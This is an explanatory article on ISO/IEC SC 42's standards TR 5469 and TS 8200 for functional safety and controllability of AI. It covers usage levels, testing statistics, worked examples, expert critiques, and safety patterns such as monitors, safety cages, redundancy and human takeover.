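# Wael William Diab and ISO/IEC SC 42 on the functional safety and controllability of AI

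## Wael William Diab, SC 42 and the basics of functional safety

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/IEC TS 8200, two documents on keeping artificial intelligence safe and under control. TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, came out in January and deals with AI in the systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, followed in April and deals with how a person or another system can take control of an automated AI system. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, wrote both. Wael William Diab, a technology strategist from Silicon Valley, has chaired SC 42 since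 its creation in 2017.

Engineers have long had standards for the systems that stop a machine before it hurts someone. Those standards suit hardware, and software that programmers write to a specification. They are hard to apply to machine learning, because developers train a model on data and then often cannot explain its behaviour or guarantee its performance. When SC 42 wrote TR 5469, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. In a 2022 article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational safety body KAN expected the coming report to lay down principles for safety-relevant AI functions for the first time. This slightly overstated the report's novelty, because ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, already had an annex on machine learning. Engineers outside the car industry, however, had little guidance.

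### Functional safety in a garage door

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) explained to an ISO/IEC workshop that its basic standard, IEC 61508, applies to every industry and covers both hardware and software. TR 5469 takes most of its safety vocabulary from part 4 of that standard. A motorized garage door can show how the terms fit together.

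The door and its motor are the "equipment under control". A heavy door on its way down is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. If the door comes down while a child is standing under it, that is a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the designer has to consider both a pinched finger every few months and a crushed child once in thirty years. The designer then reduces the risk until it is tolerable, which in TR 5469 means a level that people accept in a given context, judged by the current state of the art. The assessment has to cover proper use and foreseeable misuse, such as children racing under the closing door.

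Suppose the installer fits a light beam across the opening. When something breaks the beam, the electronics stop the motor and send the door back up. This is a safety function because its purpose is "to achieve or maintain a safe state" for one specific hazardous event. The safe state here is a door that is still or open, a condition without intolerable risk. TS 8200 has its own, wider definition. The beam and its electronics form the safety-related system. The ordinary controls have a different job, which is to raise the door when the owner presses a button. Egawa and Mariani gave the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples of safety functions in machinery. The beam is a protective stop because it works without anyone pressing anything.

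The workshop slides also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A cracked lens on the light sensor is a fault. If the sensor then reports a clear path when the child is in the way, the wrong reading is an error. A failure is the loss of the function itself, which here means that the door keeps moving toward the child.

Engineers sort failures by cause as well. A lamp burning out is a random hardware failure, which was the main worry before programmable electronics. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a programming mistake, that is present in every door of that type. Replacing the part with an identical one doesn't help, so the design or the manufacturing process has to change. As software took over more safety functions, engineers paid more attention to systematic failures and developed many methods for avoiding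 them. Those methods are harder to apply to learned functions. If a camera and a trained model replace the light beam, the model's behaviour comes from pictures and much less from a written specification. If the developers had no pictures of crawling toddlers, the mistake may be a gap in the data, which inspecting the code won't reveal.

IEC 61508 sets out risk reduction in three steps, in order of priority:

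1. Inherently safe design: a light door, a good counterweight, a motor too weak to crush anyone.
2. Guards and protective devices: the light beam.
3. Information for users: the warning label and the manual.

The order means that a label does not justify leaving out the beam. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 covers AI only there. The AI may perform the safety function, as the camera does. It may also control the door while a conventional beam keeps the door safe, or help engineers develop the safety function. The report has no method for AI in the first or third step, so it would not cover a talking door that only warned the family to stand clear.

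### How SC 42 agrees on a text

SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. Its job is to lead JTC 1's standards work on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. JTC 1 set it up at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to the committee history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat. IEC SC 65A deals with "system aspects" within the IEC's work on industrial measurement, control and automation, and is responsible for IEC 61508.

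The members of such committees are national standards bodies. Each body gathers views in its own country and sends experts to the working groups, which draft the documents. BSI, the British body, invited public comment on the proposal for TS 8200 before the project began. The Bureau of Indian Standards has reviewed its list of experts in SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, WG 3, to see who was still contributing. WG 3 drafted both TR 5469 and TS 8200, and is named on the covers of ISO/IEC's September 2023 draft of TR 5469 and late 2023 draft of TS 8200.

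SC 42 makes decisions by resolution at its twice-yearly plenaries. Most resolutions pass unanimously, but consensus does not require everyone to agree, and a minority cannot simply block a resolution. In October 2024, the committee sent a proposal on the quality of generative AI output to a ballot even though Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected and four more countries abstained (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

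The letters before a document's number show its status. A Technical Report (TR) provides information and sets no requirements. A Technical Specification (TS) can set requirements but lacks the status of an International Standard, which national bodies must also approve as a draft International Standard. Thirty-five countries voted on the draft of the committee's AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. Technical Reports and Technical Specifications also start differently. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show the committee registering a new Technical Report, on people and machines working in teams, by a simple resolution, while a proposed Technical Specification on measuring uncertainty in AI systems first had to go to a twelve-week ballot.

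Even a Technical Report goes to a final vote, and ISO/IEC put the final draft of TR 5469 to the national bodies from 6 October to 1 December 2023. A country may then adopt the text as its own. India did so in June 2024, when the Bureau of Indian Standards issued TR 5469 word for word as an "Indian Standard". Despite that label, the Indian edition contains the same information as the original and sets no requirements for manufacturers.

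### SC 65A's part in TR 5469

The report applies the ideas of IEC 61508 to AI, and the people who maintain that standard took part in its development from outside SC 42. SC 42 established a liaison with their committee, SC 65A, in October 2019, and approved the functional safety project under its own WG 3 in April 2020. A year later it agreed to ballot its members on the draft and invited SC 65A to comment. In November 2022, Egawa and Mariani described the report as "developed in liaison with" the team that maintains IEC 61508, in particular a task force on AI attached to part 3, which covers software.

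Liaison lets a committee see another's documents and comment on them, but does not make it a co-author. The foreword of TR 5469 names only SC 42 as the body that prepared it. SC 42 did not approve a joint working group with SC 65A until April 2023, when the report was nearly finished, and the approval depended on SC 65A's consent. At the same meeting, SC 42 agreed to ballot a new project to turn the subject into requirements. BSI describes the drafters of this later, joint project as a working group of experts from both committees. TR 5469 therefore benefited from functional safety expertise but does not carry SC 65A's authority, and a reader should not treat it as an extension of IEC 61508.

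### What the chair does

Diab came to the post from industry. His OECD biography credits him with more than twenty years as an executive at large Silicon Valley companies, more than 885 patents, and degrees in electrical engineering and economics from Stanford. The resolution that created SC 42 also appointed him chair. An older copy of ISO's committee page listed his term as ending in 2024, but by June 2026 ISO listed it as ending at the end of 2027. After its May plenary, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed future chairs for two other subcommittees among its major appointments, but none for SC 42. Diab therefore still holds the post in December 2026. This is probably his last term, since ISO/IEC rules limit chairs to nine years. ISO's *TMB Resolutions 2025* (2025) mention this limit in granting another committee a one-year exception.

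As chair of SC 42, Diab leads its plenaries, has prepared its business plan, and sits on the small group that drafts its resolutions. He also helps to plan its public workshops and represents it elsewhere, for instance at the World Economic Forum. The national bodies, not the chair, choose the projects by resolution and ballot. The committee appoints the working group convenors and project editors, and in October 2024 it reappointed Xiaoqi Cao of China as project editor of TS 8200. Sometimes the committee also tells the chair what to argue. In April 2024 it wanted JTC 1 to drop a rival committee's plan for a standard on testing machine learning, and it gave Diab and the committee manager written guidance on the plan.

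The experts of WG 3 drafted both documents and the national bodies agreed to them, so neither is a statement of Diab's views.

### What Diab has said

Diab set out his case for the committee's work in an interview of 19 December 2022, ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). His main theme was the "horizontal" standard, one that applies across industries. SC 42 supplies general building blocks, and committees for particular fields add what they know about their own products. He wanted trustworthiness, ethics and effects on society dealt with early and together, and he thought this approach "will help ensure that regulatory requirements are addressed". He added that voluntary international standards reduce fragmentation and so lower costs. He also stressed that the work involved regulators, ethicists and people with legal backgrounds as well as engineers.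 He mentioned functional safety once, in a list of subjects on which SC 42 was working with sister committees, and did not mention human control.

The horizontal argument has a good precedent in functional safety. IEC 61508 is a general standard from which others derive, and carmakers and machine builders have their own standards for the same discipline. SC 42 applied the idea to TR 5469 in October 2022, when it approved the form that marks the report as a horizontal document. However, a text for every industry cannot fix what counts as tolerable risk, because that depends on the context and differs, for example, between a garage door and a train. Diab's hope about regulation is harder to apply to the report. A Technical Report without requirements can explain the problems to a manufacturer, but no one can certify a product against it. The committee was then also writing a standard for AI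 management systems, which does allow outside certification, but auditors use it to certify how an organization manages AI, not the safety of a particular product.

His later statements are equally broad, and their tone is encouraging. An article of 18 October 2023, "Forging a Positive AI Mindset", opens by calling AI's spread "something to marvel at"; Quality Digest ran it under a line about dispelling fear. In February 2024, a month after TR 5469 appeared, Diab (2024), in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, presented the committee's work to the European telecommunications standards body ETSI and credited its standards with "enabling broad responsible AI adoption". He later discussed the committee on *Scaling AI With Global Standards*, a podcast from AIQURIS, which sells AI risk services. The undated episode page lists safety and "human-machine teaming" among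 the trends shaping AI, but this is the host's summary, not a quotation. When SC 42 has presented functional safety to a public audience, people other than Diab have explained it. He opened a day of one ISO/IEC JTC 1 workshop on AI, but Riccardo Mariani and Peter Deussen gave the talk there that linked AI management systems to functional safety.

Diab has said little in public specifically about TR 5469 or TS 8200, so the committee's position on when a machine should stop, or who should be able to take over from it, has to come from the texts themselves.

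## ISO/IEC TR 5469: when AI may be part of a safety function

In TR 5469, whether AI may perform a safety function depends on two grades. The usage level indicates how directly the AI affects the function, and the technology class indicates how far known methods can establish that the AI is safe. Clause 6 combines the two in a table. The grading applies to all three uses of AI that the report covers: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and in the development of safety functions. The grading, like the rest of the report, is limited to protective devices.

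### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC defined six usage levels, from AI that makes safety decisions to AI that cannot affect safety at all. On the garage door they would look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Garage-door example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A camera and a trained model stop the door |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model watches the light sensor's signal and reports a failing lamp |
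| B1 | Development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI coding tool helps write the software that stops the door |
| B2 | Development tool only, for a function that cannot | The same tool helps write a self-test that reports a dirty lens |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A model chooses when to open and close the door, and so how often the beam has to act |
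| D | Outside the safety function and fully separated from it | A model on its own computer logs which cars come and go |

An AI component's level depends on the system's design. A diagnostic model is normally at A2, but the drafters note that this evaluation can change if the system's safety depends on the diagnosis. Level C includes AI that adds protection without being essential, so a designer who keeps the light beam and adds the camera as an extra may move the camera's classification from A1 to C. The drafters suggest a similar redesign when engineers cannot construct a reliable test for the AI.

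The technology class depends on the state of engineering knowledge. A component is Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula with hand-picked numbers meets this condition, and a machine-learned one can too if engineers can analyse and verify the numbers afterwards. A component is Class II if existing standards are only partly sufficient and developers have to find additional methods for the rest. It is Class III if no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. A single product can contain components of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and fall into Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

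Put together, the grades give this result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards can apply | An "appropriate set of requirements" for each level | No adequate methods known at publication |
| D | Existing standards' concepts apply | Existing standards' concepts apply | Existing standards' concepts apply |

The same phrase appears in all five cells of the Class II column from A1 to C, and a footnote refers the developer to the literature review in later clauses to work out what is appropriate. A manufacturer learns that a camera at level A1 needs more than the old standards, but not how much more it needs than a scheduling model at level C. The Class III column is firmer, although a Technical Report cannot forbid anything. The drafters still left some ambiguity, since a later subclause on statistics mentions statistical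 evidence as part of justifying both Class II and Class III technologies.

According to another footnote, which matters more in practice, the table assumes that learning at levels A1 to C takes place only during development. A model that keeps learning in service belongs at level D, where it cannot affect the safety function, because continued learning changes the behaviour that engineers tested. Even the scheduling model at level C would have to stop learning before the installer switched it on. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC TR 5469 is less strict, saying only that systems which change their own behaviour need very careful consideration at levels A1 to C.

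### Why machine learning fits IEC 61508 badly

IEC 61508 assumes that engineers identify a hazard, write down what the system must do about it, then build the measure and test it. Machine learning complicates every step after identifying the hazard.

The training data and the function that scores the model's errors during training take the place of a full specification written beforehand. The requirement "Detect all pedestrians" does not list everything a pedestrian can look like, such as a person in a wheelchair, the drafters' example. The drafters write that "what is not in the data cannot be learned," so the developers' choice of pictures settles what counts as a pedestrian, often without anyone noticing.

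Engineers also cannot test the measures one at a time. In conventional software, they usually design measures against different hazards so that the measures do not interfere with each other, then check each one separately. A neural network has no separate part for recognising toddlers, so if the developers add pictures of crawling toddlers, retraining changes the whole network and may make it worse at recognising a bicycle.

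Test coverage is also much less informative for deep networks. Software testers count how many of a program's statements and branches their tests have run, because the structure of ordinary code roughly follows the structure of the problem. Deep networks typically have no branching statements, so testing one picture can run nearly all the code and still reveal very little about how the network will treat the next picture.

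Conditions also change after installation. "Data drift" means the inputs no longer resemble the training data, for instance because a technician has fitted a new sensor or the season has changed the light. In "concept drift", the right answer for the same input changes. If a factory speeds up a machine, a worker standing two metres away may no longer be at a safe distance, although the sensor still reports two metres. Retraining can correct both kinds of drift, but it means replacing safety software in the field, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 advises planning for that from the earliest design stage.

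In Annex A, ISO/IEC TR 5469 reviews the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends for software and judges most of them applicable to AI as well. The exceptions mostly concern the trained model, which is the component that makes the decision. Coding rules and static analysis (checking code without running it) work for the underlying libraries but are difficult to apply to the model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

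### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

For AI that existing standards cannot fully cover, TR 5469 offers a "three-stage realization principle". It divides an AI system into acquiring data, the "induction" of knowledge (including training) from data and human expertise, and the processing that produces outputs. The principle is a way of viewing the system, so developers still need a life cycle that runs from first concept to disposal.

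At each stage the developers choose the properties they want, break them into topics, look for detailed methods that deal with each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. In one of the report's examples, a car with a camera, the desired property is "specifiability", or whether anyone can state what the network should recognise. One topic under it is the policy for labelling training images. The example gives a method whose use an assessor can check: two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third person labels a random 10 per cent again.

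After meeting such criteria, the developers still have to fit them into an overall argument that the car's remaining risk is acceptable by a standard that is not specific to AI, such as "as low as reasonably practicable". This step depends heavily on judgement. Careful labelling makes a good network more likely, but TR 5469 has no formula for converting labelling quality into a probability that the network will miss a pedestrian.

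Developers also use the hazard analysis to design the data set. They check that every safety-relevant scenario has data, that the test data cover the reasonable variations of each dangerous situation, and that there are enough varied examples. They also check that results stay stable when an input changes in ways that should not matter. For the garage door, they would collect pictures of children in winter coats and at dusk, then test whether slightly darkening a picture changes the answer. ISO/IEC TR 5469 acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour, so testing remains necessary.

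### How much testing is enough

The report advises developers to derive the amount of test data from a target failure rate and a confidence level, but gives no worked figures. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a safety function fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a function failing at exactly that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

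0.999^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 failure-free trials are therefore needed. If one trial fails, the total rises to roughly 4,700. A claim of 1 in a million requires about three million failure-free trials.

Collecting 3,000 independent trials is harder than collecting 3,000 pictures, because a hundred consecutive frames of the same person walking past a camera are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The result also holds only for conditions like those of the test, and ISO/IEC call the similarity of test data and real use "a key assumption". If a door passes every trial in a bright showroom, that is little evidence of how it will perform in a dark garage in January. ISO/IEC sensibly recommend including rare but dangerous events more often than they occur in reality, but testers then have to correct for the difference between the failure rate in the test and the rate in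 service.

Simulation can provide the number of tests needed, including accidents too dangerous to stage with people, and its operators always know the right answer. But the simulator becomes part of the evidence, so the developers must show that it resembles the real world closely enough, partly by repeating some of the scenarios physically.

### The warehouse robot

Annex B.3 applies the scheme to an autonomous platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. The platform has two isolated domains. The application domain receives tasks over a wireless link, builds maps and navigates. The safety domain provides the emergency stop, a speed limit, "muting" (the temporary suspension of a protective function) and the protective stop, which is the only function that uses machine learning.

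Cameras around the robot send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away each point in the scene is and produces a depth image. Conventional software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional view and checks whether anything violates the safety rules. If so, it sends a stop signal to the motor. The network never issues the stop signal, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 puts it at level A1, the most demanding level, because it works inside the safety function and automated decisions follow from its output. This classification is right because if the network places a worker at four metres who is really at two, the robot will drive on even if the rest of the software works perfectly.

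The engineers can use existing standards to validate everything except the network and its depth image. For the network, the annex lists six properties to address, including robustness to disturbed images and "domain shift", which occurs when the warehouse differs from the places where the developers collected their training images. It analyses one property, verifiability, in detail. The developers have to define what counts as a correct depth image and which range of inputs to evaluate. They measure performance at several scales, from single pixels to sequences and whole data sets, and relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors. They test factors both singly and in combination, because dim light and a reflective floor may each be harmless alone but cause an error together. They also have to decide in advance when verification is complete, so that they cannot stop whenever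 it is convenient.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 concludes that the network is Class II because methods exist that can satisfy each property. The annex supports this only in part. It gives the analysis for verifiability at the output stage and states that the same analysis applies to the other properties. It also gives no numbers, so a reader cannot tell how large a depth error would be acceptable or how many images would suffice. The example shows a robot maker which questions to answer. A different maker could have an identical network and the same Class II label, but a data set too poor to justify deploying the robot.

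### Ladkin's objection

In March 2022, well before TR 5469 was published, Peter Bernard Ladkin, a system safety specialist in Bielefeld, questioned whether many of the people working on it understood machine learning. Ladkin (2022) wrote this in *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Two years later, Ladkin (2024) set out the full criticism in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, arguing that TR 5469 is based on a view of AI that leaves out one of its oldest safety-critical uses.

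That use is adaptive control. After a 1989 accident in which a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls, NASA built a system that let pilots fly a similar airliner using only engine thrust. The pilots moved the controls as usual, and a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands. By Ladkin's account, the network had learned beforehand and kept adapting in flight.

In the passage Ladkin quotes from TR 5469, AI consists of a "model" that holds knowledge and an "algorithm" that consults it to make, for example, a prediction. An adaptive controller sends no queries, and its output is a command to the engines, not a prediction. According to the same passage, the algorithm is like a software library and has no functional safety role of its own, whereas an adaptive controller contains the neural network and can crash the aircraft. Ladkin therefore concludes that TR 5469's considerations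 do not apply to adaptive control.

The quoted wording is not in the published report. Ladkin accessed his online references in the summer of 2023, before the final draft went to the vote, and his paper refers at one point to "the draft TR", so the quotations evidently come from an earlier draft. In the published version, ISO/IEC describe AI as a model combined with its parameters. For a neural network, the parameters are the numbers that training produces, and the model is the structure that computes an output from them. An adaptive controller also fits this description. The drafters removed the sentence denying that the algorithm has a safety role, and they now say the main difficulty is that the parameters are too complex to understand, as Ladkin would want. They also added a definition of "AI model", which Ladkin had criticised the text for lacking, but they still do not define "algorithm".

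The conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. According to a note in the published text, the diagram of the three stages omits the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions or that change the real world. A controller is such a system. Levels A1 to C allow learning only during development, so NASA's network, which adapted in flight, does not fit in the table unless designers separate it completely from the safety function. TR 5469 discusses ways to keep a controller within safe limits, but an engineer would need guidance from another source for a controller that learns while it works.

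Ladkin also proposes a simpler test, which is to establish which questions an oracle will receive from the system and whether it answers them accurately. An adaptive controller must be accurate on every input within its operating range. This test is easier to grasp than a list of six properties, but developers still face the problem of showing accuracy with a limited number of trials. Ladkin cites research in which changing only the order of the training data changed how a network made decisions, so two developers with the same data set may end up with different oracles.

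Ladkin also writes that courts and other outsiders treat IEC documents as evidence of good professional practice, whether or not they contain requirements. If so, national editions make the report more influential than its status as a technical report suggests. Denmark and Australia, like India, have adopted the text unchanged, and Britain publishes it as PD ISO/IEC TR 5469. Germany followed in July 2025 with a German-language edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which also carries a number in the electrical engineers' VDE series. *No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference in Turin four months later, reports an investigation of TR 5469 and gives its conclusion in the title.

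### ISO/IEC TS 22440: from guidance to requirements

The successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a Technical Specification, which can set the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. SC 65A, the committee behind IEC 61508, proposed it in *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, which British experts could review through BSI. ISO/IEC first planned a single document, but deleted that project on 6 May 2024 and registered a new Part 1 the same day. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application.

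The scope closely follows TR 5469, with some additions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 extends the use of AI as a development tool to verifying safety functions, and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. A joint working group of SC 42 and SC 65A is writing the series. Without requirements in Part 1 for each usage level in Class II, an assessor would have little more to check a product against than in 2024.

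The work is slow. The committee vote on a draft of Part 3 closed on 10 April 2026 according to IEC's records, or 11 April according to ISO/IEC's. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, still listed 22440 as a draft and highlighted an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix would be relevant to levels B1 and B2. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a notice for a webinar on 30 June, said the webinar would give news of the "future direction" of Part 1 and that the content could change. A committee draft normally needs revision and another vote, so the series was probably still unfinished in late 2026.

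Practitioners disagreed in 2025 about whether the effort was worthwhile. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, was involved in the drafting and argued for rules in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), a message to the mailing list Ladkin had used. Kindermann wrote that anyone who used AI in a safety function at the time would have to defend the decision after an accident, but that engineers might one day have to explain why they had not used it. Some people wanted only light rules for functions below SIL 1, the lowest of IEC 61508's four grades of dependability. Kindermann was wary, having seen developers put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". The group was about to meet in Sydney and was moving towards teaching AI developers the ordinary discipline of managing requirements, controlling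 versions and proving that a concept works.

Les Chambers, an engineer with fifty years in safety-critical systems, replied the next day that attempts to write functional safety standards for AI-driven guidance systems were "fruitless". Chambers argued that no one fully understood how such systems worked, and that the best way to reach the highest grade of dependability was to remove the AI. Bruce Hunter (2025), replying in the same thread, was also pessimistic and missed "the days of fully proven functional safety systems".

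Chambers was writing about self-driving cars, which face an almost unlimited variety of situations and need the highest grade. The objection is strong for such cars, and it resembles the drafters' position on Class III. It is weaker against the modest uses Kindermann had in mind, which have fewer kinds of input and need a lower grade. Neither Chambers nor Hunter discussed the wording of the drafts, so their messages show how experienced engineers regarded the project but not whether its requirements are good.

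## ISO/IEC TR 5469: safe states, back-up systems and human supervisors

Les Chambers's remedy was to take the AI out of safety functions. Clause 10 of TR 5469 offers a less drastic remedy, which is to keep the AI and design the rest of the system so that the AI's mistakes do no harm. ISO/IEC prefer this approach to working only on the AI's quality. This makes sense because few developers can run the millions of trials that a strict failure target requires, while engineers can use conventional methods to check a simple device that catches the AI's errors.

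The clause describes three patterns: a monitor that switches to a back-up, a supervision function that keeps the AI within limits, and redundant models whose outputs the system compares. Designers can combine them, though one is sufficient according to a note. That is optimistic, because each pattern misses errors that another would catch.

### Switching to a back-up

In the first pattern, the AI runs the equipment while a monitor looks for signs of trouble and, if it detects one, switches control to a simpler back-up that doesn't use AI. The back-up may be a second controller that does the job less well, or it may just cut the power. On a warehouse robot like the one in Annex B, the second controller could follow a painted line at walking pace. Cutting the power suits a garage-door motor but not a drone in flight.

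A monitor can check the AI's inputs, its outputs or its internal state. Checking the inputs catches situations unlike the training data, where nobody has tested the model. Simple range checks are unlikely to do this because an unfamiliar input can be made up of ordinary values. In a picture of a child dressed as a ghost, for example, every pixel has an ordinary brightness and only the combination is new. ISO/IEC therefore point developers to statistical methods for detecting anomalies, but warn that tiny changes to an input can change a deep network's answer, which makes reliable screening difficult. Checking the outputs also catches bad answers to familiar inputs, such as a depth image in which a wall jumps three metres between frames, but it misses wrong answers that are plausible.

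A monitor checks the internal state by reading the activity of the network's neurons or an estimate of its uncertainty. This check can miss errors because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence scores, both on unfamiliar inputs and after small changes to familiar ones. Suppose the monitor switches to the back-up whenever confidence drops below 90 per cent. If the network classifies a crouching child as a laundry bag with 99 per cent confidence, the monitor does nothing. Developers can calibrate the scores so that answers with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 times in 100, but they do so on test data, and the calibration may not hold in a different garage.

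The monitor may itself contain AI. The developers then have to justify how independent it is of the model it checks, since two networks trained on the same images may have the same gaps.

### Limits, and the distance to a safe state

Engineers sometimes call the second pattern a "safety cage". A supervision function without AI determines which commands are acceptable in the current situation and limits the AI to those. If the AI commands 3 m/s where the limit is 1.5 m/s, the motor gets 1.5 m/s. The cage stops a dangerous command whatever its cause and however confident the model is.

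However, if the limits are so tight that they leave the AI almost no choice, its behaviour ends up copying the limiter's, and the model adds nothing. The cage also needs trustworthy measurements. If it gets its distance measurements from the network it is supposed to limit, an error in them can let the AI drive too fast, so the designer should give the cage a separate sensor.

Both patterns are harder to apply to moving equipment because it does not respond instantly. Even if a designer has correctly defined the safe state as standing still, the equipment must be able to reach that state from its present position and speed. ISO/IEC TR 5469 says the monitor should switch early enough to allow this, since inertia or instability can carry a system into danger after the back-up has taken over.

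The clause gives no figures, so the following example is an invented one. A vehicle travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m.

If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, the vehicle travels 0.4 m before it starts to brake, so the monitor has to act while at least 1.4 m remains. If it waits until an obstacle is 1 m away, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s.

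A barrier function turns this calculation into a continuous check. For this vehicle it could be

h = d − 0.2v − v²/4,

where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The value of h is the space that would be left over after an emergency stop. While h is above zero, the AI can drive as it likes. At zero the brakes have to take over, and below zero it is too late. Control theorists call the states where h is zero or more an "invariant set", because a vehicle that starts inside the set can always stay inside it by braking in time.

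The function also helps avoid needless stops. At 0.5 m/s the vehicle needs only about 16 cm to stop, so a fixed limit of 1.4 m would halt it long before there was any danger. But the guarantee holds only if the assumptions in the formula are correct. If the AI is accelerating at 1 m/s² during the monitor's 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs 1.63 m rather than 1.4 m. If a wet floor halves the braking, it needs 2.4 m. Engineers therefore have to allow for the worst case. ISO/IEC describe such sets as typically conservative, because they do not actively steer a system back towards safer conditions. Designers can use a barrier function to trigger a conventional controller that does.

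### Comparing several models

In the third pattern, several models do the same task and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. This catches a hardware fault in one computer or an odd mistake by one model. Suppose each of three models misses one pedestrian in 100. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian about 3 times in 10,000.

The models' mistakes are rarely independent. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is of a kind that none of the models learned to recognise, such as a person in a wheelchair, the vote misses at least one in 1,000, and adding a fourth or fifth model with the same gap does not help. Engineers call this a common cause failure. ISO/IEC suggest diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, but leave open how to measure diversity and whether such measures help in choosing the models. They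 also note in an earlier clause that images crafted to fool one network generally fool networks of other designs too, so a difference in design alone is weak protection.

Developers who rely on redundancy should base their argument on testing and use simulation to show that the networks have no common cause failures. This is hard to show convincingly, because a simulator contains only the situations its builders thought of. The vote also needs a rule for when all three outputs differ, and the obvious one is to switch to a back-up.

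### The human supervisor

A supervisor in TR 5469 can be a person as well as a technical function. What the person can see and do depends on the level of automation, for which clause 8.2 adapts a scale from the committee's AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| No automation | Leaves all control to the operator |
| Assistance | Helps an operator |
| Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions by itself while an outside agent stays in control |
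| Conditional automation | Performs a specific task for a sustained period while an outside agent stands ready to take over |
| High automation | Carries out parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| Full automation | Carries out its whole mission without outside intervention |
| Autonomy | Can change its own goals or area of operation without outside oversight |

The outside agent can be a person or another system. The supervisor's job is to step in when a situation becomes critical or to approve the system's decisions. To help with approval, developers can add a tool that shows the likely outcomes of each option, such as a "what if" simulation.

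ISO/IEC warn that a person in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In their example, a self-driving car is going slowly because of black ice. The human driver has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes control. The example stops there, but a skid is the likely result. The driver was alert and the takeover itself worked, but the driver did not know the reason for the car's behaviour, so a faster takeover would only have brought the danger sooner. TS 8200, the subject of the next section, sets out the steps of such a transfer of control.

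### How well people take over

Recent evidence from real roads supports the warning, at least for partial automation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and controlled their own speed under supervision. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

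These figures show that the danger often continues to grow after a person has taken over. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, since people tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking, and the data cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. But a designer who counts on a human back-up has to leave a safety margin for the growing danger, and that margin can be large. Wang and Zhou cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In the braking example, a delay of 1.9 seconds instead of 0.2 raises the stopping distance from 1.4 m to 4.8 m.

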